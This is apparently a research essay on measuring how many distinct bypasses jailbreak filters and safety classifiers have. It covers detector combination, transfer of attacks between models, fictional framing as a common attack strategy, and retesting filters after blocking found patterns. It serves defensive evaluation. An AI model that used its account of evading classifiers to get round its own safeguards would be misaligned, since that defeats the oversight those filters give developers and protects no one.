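| | Blocks if either fires | Blocks only if both fire |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that pass | *x* ≤ 1 and *y* ≤ 1 | *x* ≤ 1 or *y* ≤ 1 |
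| Smallest change for an input at (4, 3) | Lower *x* by 3 and *y* by 2 | Lower *y* by 2 |
| Other basic way through | None | Lower *x* by 3 |
| Smallest change for an input at (2, 6) | Lower *x* by 1 and *y* by 5 | Lower *x* by 1 |

If either detector can block an input on its own, the inputs that pass form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Such a region has only one point nearest to a given blocked input. If two points were equally near, the point halfway between them would also pass and would be nearer still.

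If the system blocks an input only when both detectors fire, the region that passes is no longer convex. The points (1, 3) and (4, 1) both pass, but the system blocks the point halfway between them. An input can now pass by evading either detector. An attacker that looks for the smallest change from (4, 3) will always lower *y*, so repeated runs would agree even though lowering *x* also works. With ten detectors that must all fire, there can be ten ways to pass, or fewer if everything that evades one detector also evades another.

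With the second input included, an attacker that has to use the same change on every input would switch to lowering *x*, even for the input where lowering *y* would take a smaller change. Lowering *x* by 3 gets both (4, 3) and (2, 6) past the system, whereas *y* would have to be lowered by 5.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers resemble the first rule, because either classifier can stop an exchange. In the later version, both stages have to flag an exchange to block it, so a harmful one gets through if either stage misses it. This design uses less compute but in principle adds a way through, though the two stages may make much the same errors. An evaluator who can see both scores can record which stage missed each successful attack, which gives a rough count by filter error.

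*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers a broader family of fixed filters, which divide all inputs into two sets, at least one of them convex. Which set is convex affects whether attackers find the same bypass. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, 2010) gives the example of anomaly detectors with a spherical boundary. If such a detector passes only inputs within a distance of 2 from a typical harmless message, every blocked input has one nearest input that passes. If a filter instead blocks everything within a distance of 2 from a known attack, an input at the centre is equally far from the boundary in every direction, so attackers have no reason to choose the same one.

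### Many end points for the same attack

Neural networks can have much more complicated boundaries, which researchers have studied mainly in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes that people barely notice but that cause the classifier to mislabel it.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran the same attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The attack repeatedly changes the image to increase the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, while keeping the changes within a permitted range. On a given image, the runs ended with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted range, and their directions were nearly perpendicular to one another.

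The runs therefore did about equally well but ended at different points. An image in the standard MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, and in a space with that many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The different end points therefore need not be 100,000 separate weaknesses in the classifier. When Mądry and colleagues followed the straight line between two end points, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. That suggests a broad region of errors instead of isolated pockets, although a high loss does not guarantee a wrong label at every point on the line.

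Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would find much better end points, but they acknowledge that even 100,000 restarts could miss isolated end points that may be much stronger.

Tramèr and colleagues counted perpendicular directions instead of end points. For each image, they looked for as many perpendicular directions as possible in which changing the image fooled one network, then tested those directions on a second network. They did this with two pairs of networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. One pair was fully connected, and the other was convolutional, meaning that its networks process small patches of the image.

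| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the first network | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the second | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Share that transfers | 56% | 15% |
| Transfer rate with only one direction per image | 94% | 69% |

The 44 directions need not be 44 separate errors, because the largest permitted change had a length of 5 and, by the *c*² formula, a single flat boundary at a distance of 0.75 would also allow 44 directions. Tramèr's group take their result as further evidence that neural networks behave too linearly.

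The last two rows of the table matter more for judging transfer. With the convolutional networks, only 15 percent of the directions transferred, but an attacker that used one direction per image would see its attack transfer 69 percent of the time and might conclude that the two networks share most of their errors. Part of the gap arises because each of the many directions is meant to go just far enough past the first boundary, while a single direction can go well past it. The success rate of an attacker's preferred attack on another filter can therefore greatly overstate how many errors the filters share.

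Measurements of the boundaries support this. Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples. Along the direction of the attack, the ordinary network's boundary lay 1.64 from the image on average, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.63 apart. A change of 5 was more than enough to cross both.

### One change that works on most inputs

Many attackers of text filters want one bypass that works for many requests. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for the image equivalent, a single pattern of pixel changes that alters the label of most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then brings the total back within the permitted size.

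Each pattern was built from 10,000 images to fool one of six networks. On that network, it changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of 50,000 other images, depending on the network. On the other five, it changed between 39 and 74 percent of labels.

To explain why one pattern works on so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction of the smallest successful change for each image. These directions all lie along one line for a linear classifier with two classes, and in a deep network they varied far less than random directions would. A random change within the 100 dimensions that best summarised them changed 38 percent of labels, compared with 10 percent for a completely random change of the same size. The follow-up paper *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) traces the effect to directions in which the network's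 decision boundary curves in the same way around many images.

Researchers disagree on whether repeated runs find the same universal pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm five times on one network, with the images in a different order each time. Any two of the resulting patterns had a cosine similarity of at most 0.1, and the team concluded that the patterns were diverse, although they looked alike. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) describes patterns from the same method as very close to one another.

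Both descriptions can be right because they differ on what counts as one pattern. If we move a striped texture sideways by a quarter of the distance between its stripes, the cosine similarity between the old and new versions is about zero, but most people would call it the same texture. The same disagreement arises for attacks on text.

### Training a generator to find varied patterns

Mopuri and colleagues designed NAG to find many universal patterns for the same classifier. The classifier stays frozen while a generator learns to turn ten random numbers into a pattern of pixel changes. Training rewards the generator for changing labels and for producing patterns that lead the classifier to different outputs. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (Mopuri, Uppala and Babu, 2018) uses a similar reward for variety, because a generator trained only to change labels might learn to produce a single strong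 pattern.

NAG's results show how much the extra variety reduced the attack's success. Mopuri and colleagues measured variety by counting the labels that made up 95 percent of the classifier's predictions after the attack.

| Weight on variety | Labels changed | Labels that cover 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Moving from the lowest weight to the middle one increased the count of labels by a quarter and lowered success by only 2.4 points. An attacker optimised only for success would have given up that variety for a very small gain, as the earlier calculations for text attackers predict. The count is an imperfect measure of variety, though, because training directly pushed the classifier's outputs apart, which is close to optimising the count itself, and because different outputs need not come from different errors.

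The patterns seem to form a continuous range. When Mopuri and colleagues gradually changed the generator's input from one set of ten random numbers to another, the pattern changed smoothly and its success rate stayed high. The generator may therefore have found one large region of errors and learned to produce patterns from different parts of it. A defender would then face one connected weakness rather than many unrelated ones, although the samples can look equally varied in both cases.

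### What carries over to text

The numbers from these experiments don't carry over to text filters. An image attacker can adjust every pixel slightly without changing the correct label. A text attacker has to choose whole words and must still get a useful answer to the original request, but can usually change as much of the input as they like. There is also no straight line between two texts, as there is between two images. Most of the text attackers described so far learn only from success or failure, without access to the filter's gradients.

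When there is no natural way to measure the size of a change, attackers may find different bypasses even against a simple filter. With a KL penalty, for example, the penalty on a text depends on the starting model. Two attackers built on different models can therefore arrive at different bypasses, just as the two ways of measuring distance led to different changes in the first example. The starting model also limits where the attacker searches. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies a similar restriction in images by confining attacks to part of the input space and relating their success to the fraction of dimensions in that part.

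A linear filter can still be complicated from the attacker's point of view. The first stage of Anthropic's later classifiers is linear in the guarded model's activations, but those activations depend on the text in a very complicated way, so a flat boundary in them could correspond to many kinds of text with nothing obvious in common.

The argument about combining detectors carries over, because it doesn't depend on pixels. An attacker's preferred attack may also transfer much better than its other attacks.

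In the older work, the closest case to changing words is a malware test by Tramèr's group. Their classifiers used 1,000 features of an app, each either present or absent, and were right more than 94 percent of the time. Changing fewer than ten features on average lowered accuracy to 65 percent for a linear classifier and 72 percent for a neural network. The attacker chose the changes using the difference between the average malicious app and the average harmless one, so the attack used the data but neither classifier.

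### Attacks that work on other language models

AdvGRPO provides recent evidence on transfer between language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a single-message attacker with 14 billion parameters against GPT-4.1, using only requests from AdvBench, then tested it on three models it had never attacked.

| Model attacked | AdvBench requests | HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (used in training) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
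| Phi-4-mini | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.1% | 68.5% |

The attacker kept most of its success on all three models. On GPT-4.1, it did at least as well on requests from HarmBench, a list it had not trained on, as on those from AdvBench, its training list. But HarmBench may be easier, since the untrained attacker succeeded on 33.0 percent of its requests, compared with 23.3 percent of AdvBench's. Training raised the success rate by 46.5 percentage points on HarmBench and 56 on AdvBench.

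Attackers also differ in how well they transfer between requests. The 14-billion-parameter version of SEMA, which was also trained on AdvBench, scored 92.5 percent on that list but 84.5 percent on HarmBench. Bullwinkel's group suggest that SEMA may overfit to strategies that work on its training requests because it can't adapt to the replies.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that bypasses for deployed filters that it found using a few questions also worked on other questions. So the filters make related errors on different requests, much as an image classifier does when adding one pattern to images changes most of their labels. The result does not show how many other bypasses would work equally well.

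### Do the models share errors?

The simplest explanation of the AdvGRPO results is that the four models make the same mistakes, but the three smaller models may just be easy to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often the untrained attacker succeeds against those three, so we can't tell how much of the trained attacker's success on them came from training.

Tava's experiments provide some of the missing evidence for Phi-4-mini. The untrained attackers used the same 14-billion-parameter starting model, and their first attempts succeeded on at most 4 percent of AdvBench requests. Their instructions were different, but Phi-4-mini evidently did not let everything through.

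Still, AdvGRPO's 7-billion-parameter single-message attacker scored 80.8 percent on Phi-4-mini and 72.5 percent on the model it had trained against. A weaker filter could let an attack through because it detects very little, without sharing any particular mistake with GPT-4.1. Bullwinkel's group also found that training against a relatively strong defender produced attacks that transferred better. This fits the image results, where changes that went well past one boundary also crossed others. Attacks that transferred from a weak model to a strong one would be stronger evidence of shared errors, because the strong model is less likely to let an attack through for unrelated reasons.

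Attacks could also transfer between filters because their training data overlaps. Developers draw on much of the same public text, and their examples of harmful requests may be similar, so their models could learn the same imperfect signs of harm. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews two versions of this idea for image classifiers: that different models learn similar functions, and that they rely on the same weak features.

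Tramèr and colleagues found direct evidence that the data contributes to classifiers' errors. They changed images of the digits 3 and 7 using only the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The accuracy of four kinds of classifier fell from at least 98 percent to between 39 and 76 percent. An attacker that has never seen a filter can therefore exploit errors that come from the data.

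Yet classifiers trained on the same data can make different errors. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained an attacker to make a digit classifier report a chosen wrong digit. It succeeded 82.5 percent of the time on that classifier but only 15.7 percent on another with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On three other designs, it succeeded between 7.7 and 28.9 percent of the time. Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error, which probably lowers these figures, but the attacker had clearly learned something specific to one classifier.

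Tramèr and colleagues also built a dataset on which attacks did not transfer. They added a signal to two pixels. A quadratic classifier, which can multiply pixel values together, could identify the digit exactly from this signal, but a linear classifier could not use it. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. On the original data, more than 60 percent of attacks had transferred.

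A framing may also work well against almost any model. Attackers trained with AdvGRPO almost always presented requests as fiction. People have many legitimate reasons to ask for crime stories, and blocking all such requests would make a model much less useful, so most developers probably allow some of them. Training may also have improved the attacker's writing in ways that help against every model. In one published example, the untrained attacker surrounded its attack with remarks that gave away its purpose, and the trained attacker did not.

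The same HarmBench classifier judged the answers of all four models, so its errors could inflate every success rate. These errors can't easily explain the whole result, because the classifier would have to count about 60 percent of failed attacks as successes to raise a true success rate of 23.3 percent to 69.1 percent.

### Testing for shared errors

Overall success rates can't separate these explanations, because they don't show whether the same attacks succeeded on both models. Suppose 79 of 100 attacks pass filter A and 69 pass filter B. If 55 pass both, B lets through 70 percent of the attacks that passed A and 67 percent of those that failed, so success on A barely predicts success on B. If 65 pass both, the figures are 82 and 19 percent, which suggests shared errors. As with the success edge, the evaluator should make this comparison within each request.

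The test also needs attacks from several strategy families. If every attack is a crime story, the test can show whether the filters react to the same story details, but not whether they are all especially vulnerable to fiction. Comparing fiction with other framings on each filter, and having a second judge score the answers, would help answer that. Song's group could do much of this comparison with the attacks they have already sent to three commercial models.

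How much a second filter helps a defender depends on whether it shares the first filter's errors. Suppose two filters each let through 20 percent of attacks, and the system blocks an input if either filter fires. Only 4 percent of attacks get past both filters if their errors are independent, but 20 percent still do if their errors are identical.

An attacker that trains against both filters may still find errors they share. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator against seven image classifiers at once, and its patterns changed 80 percent of their labels on average. Another generator, trained against four of the classifiers, changed 76 percent of labels on the other three. But when Tramèr's group gave two classifiers different weaknesses, an attacker had to combine the changes that worked on each to fool both at once.

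## Blocking the patterns found and attacking again

To check whether a filter has only a few bypass patterns, an evaluator can block the ones already found and see whether the next attack is harder. If there are only a few, blocking them one by one should soon leave the attacker with nothing. If there are many, each block should make little difference. An evaluator usually can't work out a filter's error region from its decision rule. This retest is the most practical check because a defender has to repair the filter anyway.

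### Running the retest

The evaluator first removes false successes from the attacks found, then sets some of the rest aside, including every attack on certain requests. The repaired filter is trained on the remaining attacks and on harmless texts that resemble them. If the attacks are crime stories, the training data should include harmless crime stories, or the filter may learn to block the whole genre.

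The evaluator then freezes the repaired filter and starts a new search. Active Attacks similarly alternates between searching and blocking to collect more attacks, whereas a retest measures how the search changes after each block.

The new search should begin with an untrained attacker. In the earlier example with patterns A, B and C, an attacker that has trained for 50 rounds writes B or C once in about 4,500 attempts. If the defender blocks A, this attacker needs about 9,000 attempts on average to succeed once. An untrained attacker that uses all three patterns equally needs three attempts on average. Someone who continued with the trained attacker could easily conclude that the filter had no weaknesses left.

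In each round, the evaluator records the success rate at the start and end of the search, the number of attempts before the first success, any patterns that are new under the counting rule, and the share of harmless requests the filter blocks. Replaying attacks from earlier rounds is also worthwhile, because training the filter on new attacks can weaken an older block.

Software developers have the same problem when they patch a security hole. In *P2Patch* (2026), an automated attacker targeted patches that had already stopped the original exploit and found 68 further bypasses across 99 runs. Four runs were still finding new ones in the last round the budget allowed. The attacker was instructed to find bypasses that differed in substance, but no program checked that they did, so some of the 68 may be variants of one another. An evaluator who counts new patterns after each block also needs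 to check for variants.

### Three rounds on two invented filters

Suppose one filter has three bypass patterns, each making up 2 percent of the untrained attacker's attempts, and another has 30, each making up 0.2 percent. Every pattern succeeds half the time and all other attempts fail, so the untrained attacker succeeds 3 percent of the time against either filter. Each search settles on one pattern, which the defender then blocks completely.

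| | 3 patterns: average attempts to first success | 3 patterns: success rate after training | 30 patterns: average attempts to first success | 30 patterns: success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 33 | 50% | 33 | 50% |
| After one block | 50 | 50% | 34 | 50% |
| After two blocks | 100 | 50% | 36 | 50% |
| After three blocks | No success | 0% | 37 | 50% |

The trained attacker's success rate is the same for both filters until the last of the three patterns is blocked. The average number of attempts before a first success differs sooner, but individual runs vary by about as much as the average itself, so one run can't distinguish an average of 34 attempts from one of 50. Counting successes in a large batch of attempts by the untrained attacker works better. In 1,536 attempts, the original filters each let through about 46 attacks. After two patterns are blocked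 in each, the filter that started with three lets through about 15 and the other about 43.

In principle, these counts also give a rough estimate of how many patterns remain. After three blocks, the untrained attacker still succeeds 2.7 percent of the time against the second filter, and the latest block lowered that rate by 0.1 percentage points. If blocking each remaining pattern would lower it by the same amount, 27 patterns remain. But measuring such a small drop reliably would take around half a million attempts per round.

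Real patterns are unlikely to be equally common. Suppose one pattern accounts for 2.5 of the 3 percentage points and 50 rare ones share the other 0.5. Blocking the common pattern raises the average wait from 33 attempts to 200, even though 50 patterns remain. The next two blocks raise it only to 204 and 208. A single large increase in effort is therefore weak evidence of how many patterns are left, and the evaluator has to check whether the effort keeps rising after further blocks.

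### When the result misleads

A new successful attack may use an old pattern in different words. To check for this before restarting the search, the evaluator can rewrite some of the blocked attacks and apply them to the requests that were set aside. If many of the rewrites get through, the filter blocks the wording but not the pattern, and later successes from the same family may not be new patterns.

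A search may fail because the attacker lacked skill. If only 0.1 percent of attempts succeed, a group of 16 attempts has a 98 percent chance of containing no success, and a GRPO attacker rewarded only for success learns nothing from such a group. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained attacker and defender together. When both started untrained, the defender came to dominate, because stopping weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones.

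Two controls help interpret a failed attack on a repaired filter. The evaluator can run the same attacker with the same budget on the original filter, where it should succeed. The evaluator can also run it on a second copy of the filter, repaired except for one known pattern. If the search misses that known pattern, its failure to find unknown ones is not very informative. Some uncertainty remains even with a capable attacker. If 10,000 independent attempts from a fixed attacker all fail, the attacker's success rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence.

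A filter can also stop more attacks simply by blocking more of everything. For a standalone classifier, the evaluator should adjust the threshold after each repair so that the classifier blocks the same share of harmless requests as before. Ordinary user messages are not enough to measure that share, because a block on fictional framing will mostly affect people who write fiction. *PatchBench* (2026) addresses this problem for repairs to a model's internal activations by supplying verified cases in which a model gave harmful help. A researcher can repair each case and check for damage on similar prompts. The cases exclude vague or low-quality answers, which make it hard to tell whether a repair worked.

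### Learning from one example of each strategy

Some methods of blocking attacks generalise much further beyond their training examples than others. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six published attack strategies and three language models, each with a classifier that checked the user's input. The defender saw as few as one successful attack per strategy. Another language model summarised the strategy in that example and imitated it for other harmful requests, making up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The defender then retrained the classifier on the imitations and harmless queries.

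Retraining on one example per strategy cut the success rate of new attacks from the same strategies by 99.6 percent, and of attacks from altered versions of those strategies by 93.6 percent. The altered versions therefore kept 6.4 percent of their original success rate, compared with 0.4 percent for the unaltered ones.

Another defence used the same examples to write text-matching rules. These also reduced the success of the known strategies more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect against the altered versions. An evaluator who tested only the known strategies would have overrated the rules.

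Across the known and altered strategies, about 12 percent of attacks succeeded against the classifier retrained without the imitations, compared with about 1.3 percent against the one retrained with the full set. Peng's group kept the training set the same size by repeating examples when they had too few, so the gain came from more varied examples, not more data. A defender who trains only on the exact attacks from a search may therefore make the filter look harder to repair than it is.

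The classifier kept refusals of ordinary user queries close to their original level. This may be partly because, as Peng and colleagues point out, its training data included similar queries. The queries had also passed a filter for inappropriate content, so they probably included few harmless requests that look suspicious.

The altered strategies came from a prepared test set, so the experiment did not search for new attacks against the repaired classifier. Peng's group acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it. *Rapid Poison* reports that developers have since deployed the approach, including in Anthropic's safeguards, and that attackers can tamper with the data used for retraining.

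### Training on one method's attacks and facing another's

Testing a repaired model with the same attacker may not reveal the weaknesses that attacker usually misses. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of cross-test as Yun's group. They trained each copy of the target model to answer one method's attacks with a stock refusal. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three trials.

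| Attacks from | Original model | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on basic GFlowNet | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Basic GFlowNet | 93.8% | 64.1% | 19.9% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 83.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 0.8% |

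PPO and Stable-GFlowNet were about equally successful against the original model, but PPO's attacks almost never worked on any of the trained copies. On the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming, 83 percent of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded, so a defender who retested it with only PPO's attacks would have thought it nearly perfect.

Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 22.5 percent of the time against the copy trained on the basic GFlowNet method's attacks, while the basic method's attacks succeeded 0.03 percent of the time against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. This suggests that Stable-GFlowNet found most of the patterns the basic method found and many others. The result supports the larger number of clusters found for Stable-GFlowNet, and it doesn't depend on a clustering threshold.

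But the copies may also have received very different amounts of useful training data, since Jailbreak-R1 had far fewer successes than Stable-GFlowNet. The attackers chose their own harmful requests, so a copy could resist an attack because it had learned to refuse the topic. Varied attacks paired with one stock refusal may teach a model to refuse almost anything unusual. The success rates can't rule this out, so each copy also needs a test on harmless requests.

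Kwon and colleagues present the comparison as a test of transfer, which suggests that the attackers did not train again on the repaired copies. If so, the 0.8 percent in the bottom right corner means that the model learned to refuse the kind of attack Stable-GFlowNet had already written, and an attacker trained again on the repaired model might still find other kinds.

### AdvGRPO's defenders

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter defender together with AdvGRPO attackers of two sizes. They compared the results with figures that AdvGame's developers published for two other co-training methods, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. All the defenders started from the same model. The first four rows of the table give the share of attacks that succeeded on standard benchmarks. The last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender refused.

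| | Before co-training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Harmless, XSTest | 4.4% | 17.2% | 18.8% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless, WildJailbreak | 0.8% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 11.2% |

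With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO lowered attack success by 75 percent on HarmBench but by only 39 percent on DAN, the separate collection of jailbreaks. AdvGame did equally well on HarmBench and lowered attack success on DAN by 74 percent. Bullwinkel's group suspect that AdvGRPO did worse on DAN because its attacks were narrow. This is plausible because a defender trained mostly on fictional and professional scenarios has had little training on other styles.

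Other results in the table fit this explanation less well. Attack success on WildJailbreak's harmful requests also fell by 75 percent, so the defender's training helped against attacks it hadn't included. Self-RedTeam's attacker kept a balanced mix of strategies in its own published experiment, yet its defender barely improved on DAN. Varied attacks therefore aren't enough if the training has little effect overall.

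AdvGame's defender also refused more of the harmless XSTest requests, 18.8 percent compared with 4.4 to 6.4 percent for AdvGRPO. This extra caution may explain some of its advantage on DAN, but probably not all of it. Self-RedTeam's defender refused almost as many XSTest requests and was still weak on DAN. AdvGRPO's defender with the larger attacker refused about twice as many of WildJailbreak's harmless requests as AdvGame's defender did.

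The attacker's initial strength may also matter. In a separate comparison with three seeds, success on DAN averaged 22.9 percent when co-training began with a trained attacker and 29.4 percent when it began with an untrained one, but the standard deviations were about 6 points, so this difference is uncertain. AdvGame's 10.3 percent is about two standard deviations below the 22.9 percent average, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the methods.

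Narrow attacks probably contributed to the weakness on DAN, but we can't tell how much. A direct test would be to train two copies of the defender on equal numbers of successful attacks, one set narrow and the other varied, while matching the copies' refusal rates on harmless requests. Researchers should then restart the search against both copies, because the four benchmarks contain fixed attacks and can't show what a new attacker would find.

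### GPT-Red and a new round of attacks

*GPT-Red* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a much larger effort to find attacks and train against them. It mostly concerns prompt injection, and the targets are language models that learn to resist it, so the numbers don't apply to standalone content filters.

In early experiments where the attacker trained with a single defender, it often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI found that using many defenders with different strengths gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weakness. In one demonstration, an attacker trained against nine frozen models, and the attacks it found for one model did not always work on the other eight. OpenAI also reports, without publishing the data, that attackers trained against defenders that did not adapt worked well mainly against the model they had trained on and were more likely to collapse.

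An evaluator could apply the same idea to a single filter by making several copies of it and blocking a different known pattern in each. An attacker would then need at least two of the known patterns, or a new one, to succeed against every copy.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back whole datasets and one domain, agentic coding, from training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89 percent in the best case. It resisted 95.9 percent of one family of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2 percent for the older GPT-5.1. The two models also differ in other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain the whole improvement.

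The closest thing to a retest was a new round of attacks on scenarios based on a public competition. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise each attack before submitting it, but its success rate stayed below 4 percent. The competition's original human attacks all failed, though one was initially graded as a success by mistake.

These results are encouraging because GPT-Red could adapt to the repaired model during each attack. But its training against earlier models had already shaped how it attacked. An attacker trained from scratch against GPT-5.6 might find different weaknesses. The human attacks are useful because they come from another source, though people wrote them in 2025 for other models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

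### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

Blocking may work better than the number of different attacks suggests if new attacks mostly recombine a small set of known elements, such as a fictional frame, a persona or disguised wording. Ten elements can make 175 kinds of attack: 10 that use a single element, 45 that use two and 120 that use three. A filter that recognised each element in any combination could stop them all after learning ten elements, rather than 175 separate combinations.

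The tests in *Rapid Response* offer some support for this view. One altered strategy added a kind of disguised wording that another strategy in the training data already used. Others changed the encoding or added another instruction of a familiar type. The retrained classifier's strong results therefore suggest that it can handle many recombinations and close variants, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks with an element missing from its training data.

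Another problem with the argument is that, in hindsight, an evaluator with a broad enough list of elements can describe almost any new attack as a combination of old ones. Tava's low similarity threshold may have had a similar effect, placing new attacks in old families. Even if the description is accurate, a filter may not recognise the combination. A filter also can't simply block every element, because harmless writing uses them too.

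GPT-Red may be a counterexample. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning tended to appear later in training than simpler ones, and they usually worked on GPT-5.1, which already had substantial training against other prompt injections. Classifying these attacks as impersonation, though possible, would not have helped the model resist them.

A better test would fix the list of elements in advance. The evaluator could train a filter on attacks that combine elements A with B and C with D, then test it on A with C, B with D, and a new element E. If the filter stops the new pairs but lets E through, training on known elements helps only against recombinations of them. How long the repair lasts would then depend on how often attackers find new elements. The evaluator can measure this by counting the new elements found each time the search restarts.
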